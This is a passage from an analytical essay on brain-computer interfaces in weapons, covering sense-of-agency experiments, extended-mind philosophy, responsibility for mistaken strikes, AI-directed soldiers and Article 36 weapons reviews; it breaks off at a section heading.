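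A confirmation step meets Koecke's objection almost completely. The interface would search with the fast response and fire only on a deliberate command, combining Mode B's search with Mode A's trigger. She mentions that researchers are already working on hybrid systems that use both kinds of signal. The operator could also give the final command with an ordinary button, which would take only a fraction of a second longer. Using a button would also comply with a ban on brain interfaces that control weapons directly, which Gielas raises as an option. Such a ban would prohibit Mode A, which Koecke considers lawful.

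Brain signals might be more useful for stopping a weapon than for firing it. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a signal called an error-related potential, and Gielas describes early experiments that used it to correct robots. A gun could highlight a target, wait, and hold fire if that signal appeared. An interface might also detect that a soldier had tried too late to stop his finger, and block the shot. Neither signal would be a conscious veto, and both would sometimes stop a lawful attack by mistake. But mistakenly holding fire is much safer for civilians than firing because of a misread signal.

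### Trained reflexes

Armies already train soldiers to fire before they have thought about it. A soldier who is ambushed may shoot at a muzzle flash within a fraction of a second, and his lack of deliberation does not by itself legally make him a criminal or his rifle an unlawful weapon. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to condemn Mode B for relying on the same trained recognition.

One difference is that a soldier acting on reflex must still raise the rifle, aim and pull the trigger. Until the last fifth of a second or so, he may be able to stop if the figure turns out to be a boy with a stick. Mode B removes those movements and the time they take. His reflex is also a response to one dangerous moment, whereas an interface that shows him several images a second gives him hundreds of people to react to, most of whom are no threat to anybody.

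The more important difference is that the soldier controlling Koecke's ground vehicle is not inside it. The law tolerates the reflex because a soldier under fire at close range often has no feasible way to look again. If the vehicle's controller takes another second, he may lose a machine gun or a target, and he may sometimes fail to protect troops nearby, but he will not die for hesitating.

This comparison supports her conclusion about the vehicle she describes but suggests that her rule is too broad. When there is no time for a conscious decision, the lack of a veto is not decisive, because an ordinary soldier would not have one either. An incoming rocket is the clearest case, but an automatic defence such as Iron Dome can respond to it without using anyone's brain signals. A firing interface would therefore rarely be both necessary and better than the alternatives.

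## Can an operator's feeling of control be measured and trusted?

An operator who confirms each target with a button may feel that the machine made the decision, even though she can stop the weapon. She may also feel fully in charge of a shot that the machine chose. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling or judgment that one caused an action and its result. They have measured it in people who supervised an autopilot, moved a robotic hand with brain signals, or gave somebody electric shocks under orders. None of these people controlled a weapon, so applying the results to an augmented operator involves some guesswork.

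### Feeling and judgment

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgment of agency. The feeling is the background sense of control people have as they act, without thinking about whether they are in control. The judgment is the conclusion they reach when they consider whether they caused something. Suppose the drone operator presses a switch to zoom the camera and the picture goes black. The blackout doesn't feel like something she did, because she expected a closer view, but if nobody else is at the controls she will probably conclude that she caused it.

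People can feel in control when they are not. Moore cites a survey of New York pedestrian crossings which found that most of the buttons do nothing, because timers control the lights, yet few people who press them notice. Some patients paralysed by a stroke insist that they have just moved the paralysed arm.

A judgment of agency may also cover only part of what happened. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives the example of a man in a firing squad who knows whether he pulled the trigger but not whether his rifle held the blank. An operator could likewise be certain that she gave the command to fire without knowing how much the software had influenced her choice of target. Asking her how much control she felt is not much use unless the question specifies which part of the process it covers, such as choosing the target.

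### Timing a key press and a tone

People who rate their own control may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or what makes them look good. Many researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, in which the time between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it was.

*Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* (Bonuomo, Perrotta and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a red dot circles a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. The volunteer presses a key whenever she likes, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the dot was when she pressed the key or, in other rounds, when she heard the tone. She also does rounds with only a key press or only a tone, which show her usual error for each. Suppose her usual error is zero. When her press causes the tone, she places the press 20 milliseconds too late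 and the tone 50 milliseconds too early, so the gap seems to last 180 milliseconds instead of 250. When people move involuntarily, as when a magnetic pulse makes a finger twitch, the gap tends to seem longer than it was.

A simpler version asks people to estimate the gap in milliseconds. In one experiment, volunteers estimated a 100-millisecond gap at 210 milliseconds on average when they pressed the key with a finger, and at 290 when a robotic hand pressed it for them. Both estimates are far too long, but researchers look only at the difference and treat the shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

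Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the gap between an action and its effect, measures the sense of having acted. It might instead reflect only the belief that one event caused the other. If so, a person who watched a machine press a key should also perceive a shorter gap between the press and the tone that followed, as long as she thought one had caused the other.

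Researchers also disagree about where the sense of agency comes from. According to the comparator account, the brain uses a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that she did it. According to the cue-integration account, which Moore helped to develop, that match is one of several clues. Others include what the person sees and what she believes about who else might have acted, and the brain gives most weight to the clues that are most reliable at the time. The user of a brain interface doesn't move, so she gets little information from her muscles and has to rely more on the screen. If the cue-integration account is correct, whoever designs the screen can influence how much in control she feels.

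### Sharing the work with an autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, to steer a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also dialled it in, so participants only pressed the button. At the fourth the computer did everything while they watched. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level, they rated how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

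Each step the computer took over made the delay seem longer and lowered the rating. The two measures were strongly correlated (−0.84 on average), although each person's correlation came from only four data points. But when the delay was 750 milliseconds, automation made no significant difference to the estimates. This is puzzling because other experiments find binding at much shorter delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own window in which binding occurs. Even the longest delay they tested is brief compared with a missile's flight, which may last many seconds.

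The result bears on the dispute about causation because, at three of the four levels, the same button press engaged the manoeuvre and the same delays followed, yet the estimates differed. So binding seems to depend on more than the timing of a cause and its effect. But *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the result as a weaker perception of cause and effect. That is also plausible, since someone who only approves a computer's choice may well regard the computer as the real cause.

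An operator who confirms targets that an interface has picked out is in much the same position as the people who only pressed the button. She would probably feel less that the shot was her own doing than if she had found the target herself. That feeling would fairly accurately reflect how much of the work she had done, but it would mislead her about her power to stop the weapon, which is complete.

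A weak sense of agency might also make her less likely to use that power. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that a weak sense of agency is one reason operators fail to take over when automation breaks down, and cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of such a failure. In 2016, Moore still considered the link between the sense of agency and performance unproven.

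AI assistance adds another complication because it can change how many choices an operator appears to have. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one. An operator whose software offers three possible targets may therefore feel more in control than one whose software offers a single target, even if both displays leave out the same farmhouse full of civilians.

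### Moving a hand with brain signals

*How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) describes the robotic hand experiment, which used the results of 27 of its 30 volunteers. The volunteers first pressed a key with a finger and estimated the delay before a tone. They then learned to make the robotic hand press the key by imagining a movement of their own right hand, while electrodes on the scalp picked up the signal. They kept their own hand still, so they had none of the bodily sensations that normally come with pressing a key.

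Overall, participants estimated the delay to be about the same with the robotic hand as with a finger. Caspar and colleagues concluded that missing bodily feedback did not reduce the sense of agency. But the results varied with the length of the delay. A 100-millisecond delay seemed shorter when people used a finger, while a 700-millisecond delay seemed shorter with the robotic hand (541 milliseconds, against 624 with a finger). People may have paid less attention to the delay while they were concentrating on an imagined movement.

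In a second study, another 30 people used only the robotic hand, on two days. They gave shorter time estimates on trials when they felt more in control of the hand, but the link was very weak. The correlation was −0.106, which means that felt control accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the estimates. Their judgments of control were partly accurate, because people whose brain signals the software decoded more accurately felt more in control, even though nobody had told them how accurate it was.

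The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that binding tracks actual control, which Caspar and colleagues do not pursue. The volunteers had almost perfect control of their own fingers but much less of the robotic hand. In the second study, the software correctly distinguished imagining from resting only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. If binding closely followed actual control, the finger should have produced clearly shorter estimates overall. The experiment had no condition in which the key moved without the volunteer's intention, so it can't show whether the robotic hand produced a strong sense of agency or the task measured agency poorly.

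Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied a man whose spinal injury had paralysed his hands. He had used an implant for two years. It detected which of four hand movements he intended, and electrodes on his forearm then made his muscles perform it. On half the trials, the researchers produced the opposite movement, such as closing his hand when he meant to open it. After each movement, he said whether he had generated it.

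When he could judge only from a virtual hand on a screen, he said yes on 93.8 per cent of the trials that matched his intention and 5.2 per cent of those that did not. When he could judge only from his muscles, the figures were 97.5 and 8.8 per cent. This high accuracy suggests that people can tell when an interface has plainly not done what they intended.

He did much worse when the researchers made the virtual hand on the screen move differently from his real hand. When his real hand did the opposite of what he intended but the virtual hand moved correctly, he still said he was in control 52.2 per cent of the time. When his real hand moved as he intended but the virtual hand did not, he said he was not in control 31.1 per cent of the time. If his real hand is what matters, all of these answers were wrong. However, the question asked about "the movement" when there were two, and he is only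 one patient.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those conflicting trials in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*. They found that the timing of a slow brain rhythm in the half-second before the movement helped predict whether he would say yes. His answer thus depended partly on the state of his brain before the movement began.

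The same man also did a version of the clock task. He judged his voluntary movements to have happened about 498 milliseconds too early, and movements that the device produced at random about 384 milliseconds too early. In the ordinary task, people place a voluntary key press later, closer to the tone it causes. He placed his voluntary movements earlier, and Bertoni and colleagues think he drew them towards his intention to move. A researcher who scored him by the rule for key presses would conclude that he had less agency when he moved on purpose.

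Sight seems to matter more for some users than for others. The implanted man relied somewhat more on his muscles than on sight, whereas Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that users of another brain interface relied more on sight. They also studied feedback that corrects a poorly controlled action. Designers have good reasons to correct errors, but if users judge mainly by what they see, a correction can make them feel responsible for accuracy that came from the software. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, want to use vibration to give people with sensory loss a stronger sense of agency. This is a worthwhile aim for a prosthetic arm, but on a weapon, vibration after each shot could strengthen the operator's feeling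 of control whether or not the decision to fire was hers.

### Currents and drugs

Patients sometimes say they made movements that a surgeon's electrode caused, but there is little evidence that a weak current through the scalp affects the sense of agency. Bonuomo and colleagues ran three experiments using 2 milliamperes for 20 minutes. In the first two, with 15 and 14 people, they placed one electrode over the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and the other over the prefrontal cortex, hoping to strengthen binding. In the third, with 15 people, they repeated an earlier experiment in which stimulating part of the parietal cortex had weakened binding. The current had no significant effect in any of the three experiments. However, only seven people in the first experiment received real stimulation, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their analyses had little statistical power. An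 army therefore couldn't use null results like these to approve a headset.

A current that moves the muscles directly is more worrying. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers made people push something sooner than they would have unaided, and that users kept their sense of agency if the timing was right. If a device did this to an operator's trigger finger, she could sincerely say afterwards that she had fired, without knowing that the device had taken away her last chance to stop.

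Drugs might affect the score without affecting control. *It's Not My Fault* cites evidence that medication acting on dopamine strengthened binding in people with Parkinson's disease. Dextroamphetamine, used as a go pill, also increases dopamine activity, so a pilot who takes it might show stronger binding even if she has no more control over the aircraft. But Parkinson's disease itself disrupts dopamine, so dextroamphetamine may not have the same effect on a healthy pilot.

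### Obeying orders

The experiments closest to military life involve no device. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, had one volunteer decide whether to give another a painful electric shock in return for a little more money. In a second condition, the experimenter told the volunteer whether to give the shock. Each key press also triggered a tone, and volunteers judged the delay between the press and the tone as longer when they were following orders. The key press was the same in both conditions, so this is further evidence that binding reflects more than cause and effect.

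*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with soldiers. It compared each person's estimates with that person's own average, so a negative score means the delay seemed shorter than usual. The 39 civilian students scored −0.17 when free to choose and 0.11 under orders. The 38 junior officer cadets scored −0.03 when free and showed no significant difference between the two conditions. In a second study, 30 senior cadets showed much the same pattern as the civilians, while 27 privates, like the junior cadets, did not.

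Caspar and colleagues conclude that working in a strict hierarchy may weaken soldiers' sense of agency even when they are free to choose, and that officer training may restore it. The first conclusion is hard to establish because the scoring is relative to each cadet's own average. A cadet who felt strongly in control in both conditions would score about the same as one who felt weakly in control in both, so the cadets may have kept a strong sense of agency under orders. The second conclusion is also uncertain, because the researchers compared different people at different ranks rather than following the same cadets through training.

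The researchers also recorded the same soldiers' early brain response to the tone, as a sign of how fully people process the results of their actions. Orders reduced this response in junior cadets but did not change binding, while in senior cadets they changed binding but did not significantly reduce the response. Which group appears to have felt less responsible under orders therefore depends on the measure used.

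Sense-of-agency scores seem least reliable as a measure of control when people disobey. A soldier who refuses an order is clearly deciding for herself, but *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets showed a lower implicit sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so to spare somebody. An operator who refused to bomb the compound because children were there might therefore get a low score even though she made a good decision.

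### Using the scores

A designer could still learn something from these measures by having the same operators try two versions of an interface. If their sense of agency falls sharply with one version, the designer should find out why. One possible cause is in the title of *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability of human operators*. Another is the way people give commands. Experiments described by Moore and in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) found stronger binding when people tapped their own arm than when they pressed a key, and weaker binding when they spoke. Changing the input method could therefore change the score without changing what the operator can do.

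For that reason, when an army chooses an interface, the accuracy of an operator's feeling of control should matter more than its strength. Suppose an operator goes through 100 simulated attacks, and in 20 of them the software secretly changes her command. After each attack, she says whether the outcome was what she had decided. With one interface, she rates her control at nine out of ten but claims 15 of the 20 altered attacks as her own. With another, she rates it at six out of ten and claims only two. The army should buy the second, provided that she doesn't also disown too many of her real decisions.

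Operators could do the same exercise in training, once rested, once tired and once on a stimulant, to learn in which state they are most likely to mistake the machine's work for their own. The exercise could also test whether pilots who come to feel at one with an AI can still tell what the AI contributed.

A court, however, would need to know about a single past shot. Binding is an average of many judgments about tones or messages that come just after a key press, so it can't be measured for that shot afterwards. A laboratory test six months later would measure the accused in a different state, doing a different task. If she knew how the test was scored, she could also fake weak binding by saying that every delay felt long.

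Even an honest score might depend on the outcome of the attack. *It's Not My Fault* found that binding was weaker when an action lost money than when it gained money. If killing a child has a similar effect, an operator who killed one would score lower than an operator who killed a fighter, although both had the same control when they fired. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found that people's ratings of their own control fell under orders but did not depend on the outcome, whereas binding under orders was stronger when the outcome was good. Because the two measures can differ in this way, lawyers on each side could choose the one that helped their case.

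According to The Psychologist, some of the researchers argued after the 2016 experiment that the law should focus more on people who give orders than on those who obey them. There are good reasons for this, since commanders usually know more and have more power, but their agency scores don't support it. In *Only giving orders?*, commanders who ordered somebody else to give the shocks also showed less agency than people who chose freely and acted themselves. If a court treated a low score as an excuse, both the officer who ordered an unlawful strike and the operator who carried it out might have one.

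Patrick Haggard, who helped develop the binding method, says in Discover's *Milgram Revisited* that science can clarify how minds work but society must choose its rules through law. The law holds soldiers responsible for obeying plainly criminal orders, even if they felt little control over what they did. An operator's account of how much control she felt is still useful, because it may lead investigators to a misleading display or a device that moved too soon.

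## Do an operator and a brain interface form one decision-maker?

Asking how much of a shot came from the operator and how much from her device assumes that the two are separate. Some philosophers think the mind can extend beyond the body into the things a person uses. If they are right, a brain interface might be as much a part of the operator's thinking as her memory is, and a decision that depended on it might be her own.

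### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but only about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to choose a button, and players often use the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they see no reason to exclude the button's just because it happens outside the skull. Philosophers call this reasoning the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside.

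Their best-known example applies the same idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto, because the entry guides him as her memory guides her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if nothing inside his head had been different.

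Clark and Chalmers find Otto's case convincing for four reasons. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They are unsure whether a belief needs this past endorsement, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

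### Would an AI threat assessment qualify?

Suppose the drone operator has an implant through which an AI sends its assessments directly to her brain. A man carries a long thin object out of the truck, and it occurs to her that he is armed. Nobody has built such an interface, but it resembles the one Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagined.

The operator's implant could meet the availability conditions fairly well. She would have it whenever she was on shift, and switching it off to go home wouldn't matter, because the brain also loses some of its abilities in sleep. Jamming is more of a problem, because an enemy would try to block the link just when she needed it. Clark and Chalmers concede that a notebook would count less clearly as part of its owner's mind if it were often missing when needed. The operator would also have to rely on the implant habitually. If she often made up her mind without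 it, it would be more like a reference book.

Trust is the most troublesome condition. In a later version, Clark says that the person should usually accept the information without the critical scrutiny she would give somebody else's opinion. Adams and Aizawa restate this version in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* before attacking it. But the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. An operator who checked every assessment against the camera would be doing her job properly, but the implant would then fail the test for being part of her mind. It would pass if she accepted every assessment automatically, though she might then be breaking the law.

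That conflict is slightly less serious than it looks, because she doesn't check her own eyesight every time either. She looks again only when something seems wrong, and she could treat the implant the same way. However, she has had a lifetime to learn when her eyesight is unreliable and may have had only a few weeks with the software. The next update could also change the mistakes the software makes.

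The assessment also lacks past endorsement. Otto wrote down the address himself, but the operator has never seen this man before, so she cannot already have endorsed the claim that he is armed. At most, she approved of the system when she agreed to use it. Its new assessment of a stranger is more like a remark from a colleague than an entry in Otto's notebook. If she had instead spent three weeks watching the compound and recording which houses were occupied, and the implant showed her those notes whenever the camera passed over a house, the notes would be much like Otto's.

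If past endorsement were not required, and Clark and Chalmers are half inclined to drop it, an enemy who hacked the link and labelled farmers as fighters might have given the operator new beliefs of her own. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook. It seems better to say that the software's assessment becomes the operator's belief only when she accepts it. The software might still be part of her thinking in the more limited way that the Tetris button is, because that claim is about a process rather than a belief.

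### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", concluding that something is part of a mind because it is connected to one. They open their criticism with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is connected to the muscle but is not part of it. Similarly, a rock does not become part of someone's memory just because they always carry it, use it a lot and trust it implicitly.

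Adams and Aizawa think a theory of the extended mind must first explain what makes a process count as thinking. They propose that thinking must involve meaning that does not come from convention. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a white flag does not get its meaning from an agreement. They also say the brain can handle language and recognise faces, while devices such as DVD players and digital cameras can't, because it processes information differently. Computers now do both, so the example is out of date. Adams and Aizawa could still reply that computers do them in a different way. Software that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich is some evidence for this.

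A box on a screen labelled "threat" has a meaning that people gave it, so Adams and Aizawa's test would exclude the software that displays it. The test would not clearly settle the status of a pattern that an implant produced in the operator's brain. Adams and Aizawa argue that nobody can assign a meaning to a brain state by agreement, because nobody can pick out the state, though they allow that some science-fiction technology might change this. An implant that produced a pattern of brain activity its engineers had chosen to mean "threat" would come close to being that technology.

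Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that much of the dispute came from "crossed wires" and that the objection does not undermine the argument. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind. The most natural defence is that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it does the job of a memory, which the rock does not, and that connection alone was never supposed to be enough. A single nerve cell doesn't know that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of a mind that does. This seems a good answer to the joke, although it doesn't settle how closely a device must match what a brain does.

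### Who is to blame when the device is wrong?

An AI could label a length of pipe as a rocket launcher, and the operator could then fire and kill a plumber. People who describe the operator and her brain interface as merged may draw any of three conclusions, each with different consequences for blame.

If the device is part of the operator, control stays human and the mistake is hers, much as if she had misread what she saw. It would still be an honest mistake, and a court would ask whether she had taken feasible steps to check. The danger is that everyone else could escape blame. The army might say that she misperceived the pipe when in fact its contractor had trained the software on too few pictures of plumbers. But the device's makers would still be responsible for its defects, just as the manufacturer of a defective lens has to answer for the defect even after a surgeon has made the lens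 part of her body.

A different conclusion is that the operator and the device form a joint agent, like a two-person crew, so responsibility must be divided. *Cyborg Mind* asks whether the soldier, the interface or the programmer is to blame when a drone under neural control bombs the wrong target, and suggests that separating the operator from the system would be difficult. In *Weaponising neurotechnology* (2014), Noll makes the more radical claim that humanitarian law presupposes thinking that takes place in one human being. He argues that weapons which spread thinking across people and machines also blur the line between superior and subordinate, on which responsibility depends. Work described by the Oxford Uehiro Centre similarly concludes that minds linked by technology fit poorly with accepted ways of holding individuals or groups responsible.

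Only the human member of a joint agent can stand trial, pay compensation or feel remorse, so if a court assigned 40 per cent of the blame to the AI, nobody would bear that share. *Cyborg Mind* reports that the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took the position in 2017 that responsibility should always lie with a human being. Responsibility need not fall on the operator alone. Blame is not a fixed amount, and two people who plan a murder together can both be fully guilty of it. Likewise, the operator who carelessly failed to look again is no less to blame because an engineer was careless too.

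The remaining possibility is that she has become the device's instrument. The AI chooses the target and she carries out the choice, like a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb. Blame then falls on whoever set up the arrangement, such as a commander who knew that the software confused pipes with launchers. If nobody knew or should have known, there might be no guilty person.

Koecke classes the soldier as part of a means of warfare even in Mode A, where the soldier fires deliberately. Somebody can therefore count as part of a weapon system for legal purposes and still make the decision, so her classification does not show that the soldier and the interface form one decision-maker.

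### Why the location of thinking does not settle responsibility

The extended-mind argument is about where thinking happens, but responsibility depends much more on what a person knew and could control. We don't blame people for movements caused by a seizure, even though it takes place entirely inside the brain. If Otto uses his notebook to plan a burglary, the plan is his even though the notebook is outside his head. Moving the same AI from an operator's tablet to her implant might bring it inside her mind, but her blame depends on whether the move made the AI's errors harder to catch.

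Work on actions performed through brain interfaces supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the philosophers Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argued that the law should generally treat such actions like ordinary ones, and should widen its definition of action beyond willed bodily movement. They made an exception for some cases, because users may have limited control over the brain states that operate a device and be less able to foresee the results. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, raise the same doubt about evidence. Even if a recording showed that a harmful command began in the user's brain, the command might have come from an "automatic" thought that she could hardly control. Koecke's Mode B soldier would be in that position every time the gun fired.

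An interface that sends information into the brain creates a further difficulty, because the user may not know what it has changed. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* compares this to autocorrect, which fixes typing errors but sometimes alters the meaning before the writer notices. A log could show that the word "armed" reached the operator half a second before she fired, but not whether she was entitled to rely on it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) draws this distinction for military AI in general, arguing that being able to trace a decision is not the same as holding somebody accountable for it.

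Bächle (2026), in *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier*, takes the idea of shared cognition further by describing thinking as a relation that body and environment constantly re-establish. He thinks this calls familiar assumptions about control and responsibility into question. It does count against the idea that a soldier decides everything alone, but armies have never worked like that, and courts already deal with gun crews, spotters and faulty maps without first deciding where anyone's mind ends.

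The extended mind thesis could still make a moral difference. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the implant is part of the operator's mind, an overnight update that makes it more likely to classify objects as weapons alters her mind without her consent. Someone who rejects the thesis can still think she should be told about the update before her next shift.

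### The pilot who feels at one with the AI

Several air forces are developing armed drones that would fly beside a crewed fighter, a concept known as the Loyal Wingman. The American version might have up to five drones for each jet. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark asks what would happen if the pilot supervised them through a two-way brain interface. He accepts that it might save lives, because brain signals are faster than hands and a pilot could act sooner to stop a drone that had mistaken an airliner for an enemy aircraft.

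Enemark worries about the information coming back to the pilot. A pilot who reads the AI's recommendation on a screen can see that it comes from the AI and can disagree with it. If the same data went straight into her brain, he argues, she might come to feel "at one" with the AI, and the idea of overriding it would no longer make sense to her. She would then have no independent influence over the drones, despite formally supervising them.

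The last step of this argument doesn't follow, because a pilot could take an assessment for her own and still doubt it. People often overrule their own thoughts. A walker who mistakes a stick for a snake assumes the thought is her own, but she looks again and corrects herself. But the pilot would probably lose the ability to distrust the AI as a source. She can ignore a warning light if she learns that it is faulty. If she learns that the AI is bad at recognising airliners but can't tell its assessments from her own hunches, she won't know which hunches to ignore.

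Enemark calls forecasts of such interfaces long-range and speculative, and he cites no experiment in which a user became unable to think of overriding a machine. The closest evidence concerns the sense of agency over movements. The paralysed man with an implant usually noticed when his hand did the opposite of what he intended, unless what he saw on the screen misled him. But a movement is much easier to check than an opinion about a distant aircraft, so his case does little to confirm or refute Enemark's prediction.

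Enemark also warns of a danger to captured pilots that does not depend on how they feel. Captors are normally forbidden to attack a pilot they have disarmed. But if a pilot's implant could still summon an armed drone and her captors could not jam it, they could not disarm her without hurting her, because the controls would be part of her body. They might regard her as a continuing threat and kill her or cut the device out.

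### Humans directed by machines

A person can become a machine's instrument without a brain interface. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, dispute the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of a human leading a team of machines to a centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body. They expect more minotaurs, which have a bull's head on a human body. AI is improving faster at recognising targets and setting priorities than robots are at crossing mud or loading guns, so they think machines will increasingly do the planning while people do the physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with algorithms assigning workers items to collect and directing them to each one.

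Sparrow and Henschke predict that in combat, an AI that begins as an adviser will end up effectively giving orders. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right. The AI may also have information from drones and satellites that a soldier lacks, so ignoring its advice could put her comrades in danger. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that some existing air-defence guns are already "minotaurs", teams in which the machine directs the human, because the human who must authorise each shot is unlikely to contradict the computer.

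These soldiers would at least know that the machine was directing them, and they could refuse, which Enemark's pilot might not think of doing. But refusing is of limited use when the advice is a factual claim rather than a plainly unlawful order. If the AI reports that the man behind a wall is armed, a soldier who can't see him has no obvious reason to object.

Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that whether a human is in charge also depends on where one draws the boundary around the team. If an AI directs a squad and a human officer directs the AI, a soldier in the squad could be an instrument even though the army as a whole remains under human control. They expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command responsible. This is plausible, but that person would have to know enough about the AI to deserve the responsibility. Their forecast is better supported than Enemark's, since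 it draws on evidence from warehouses and studies of trust in automation, but nobody has shown that soldiers will come to treat an AI's advice as an order.

### Can close coupling keep judgment human?

Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, are more hopeful. They argue that networks linking operators' brains to weapons can close the gap in responsibility by keeping a human "in the loop" to apply legal and ethical judgment. They say this requires, among other things, a collaborative form of command and a framework of "cyborg ethics". They state that they are not presenting a programme of neuroscience, so their claim is also a prediction. Afina thinks that an interface connected to an AI could help people verify information in time, if researchers first understand such connections much better than they do now.

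The hopeful view is right that an operator who receives information too late, or can't absorb it, has no real chance to apply the law to it. If the implant alerted her to children in the compound a second before she would have noticed them herself, she would have more information on which to base her judgment. This benefit requires a fast connection between her and the AI, but the two don't have to become one decision-maker.

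Keeping the operator's judgment separate from the AI's can reduce wrongful attacks. Suppose the cameras show 100 unarmed men. The AI wrongly labels five of them as armed, and the operator, judging alone, would wrongly pick out ten. If their mistakes are unrelated and the weapon fires only when both agree, the expected number of wrongful attacks is one for every 200 unarmed men. If she adopts the AI's judgments, it rises to ten for every 200. These figures are invented, and real mistakes overlap, because a pipe may look like a launcher to both of them. Requiring agreement also lets more fighters escape. But the example shows that an operator can be useful without being better than the AI, as long as she judges independently.

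An interface could protect some of the operator's independence by withholding its assessment until she has recorded her own. This would delay her by a second or two, which she can usually spare when she is watching a compound from a distant base.

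## Does a soldier's enhancement need a legal weapons review?

Long before an operator first puts on an interface, the army has to decide whether the device will wait for her own assessment. Lawyers can influence such decisions through the legal review of new weapons, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. But the article covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare, and it isn't obvious that an enhancement such as a go pill is any of these. In Nextgov's *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether reviews should cover technologies that typically act only on the person who uses them.

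### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty applies in peacetime and starts at the research stage. Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the review is meant to prevent the use of weapons that would always be unlawful and to restrict the use of those that would be unlawful only in some situations.

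Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, says that a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it, provided they know enough law. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to review their new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites.

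The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but conduct reviews anyway. The United States set up a formal procedure in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. It regards reviews as a matter of policy, and its rule covers weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods in general. Israel calls legal review the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that the law requires one. Buchan argues that such states still have a narrower legal duty, because the Geneva Conventions require every state to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and a state can hardly do that without checking a weapon before it reaches the battlefield.

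The narrower duty would not cover early research. According to Moulin's *No More Humans?*, DARPA confirmed in September 2018 that a person with an experimental brain interface had commanded several simulated jets. If the aim was to control armed aircraft, a party to the Protocol would arguably have had to start a review by then. On Buchan's account, the United States could wait until it wanted to put the interface into service.

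### A tablet, a headset, an alert and a trigger

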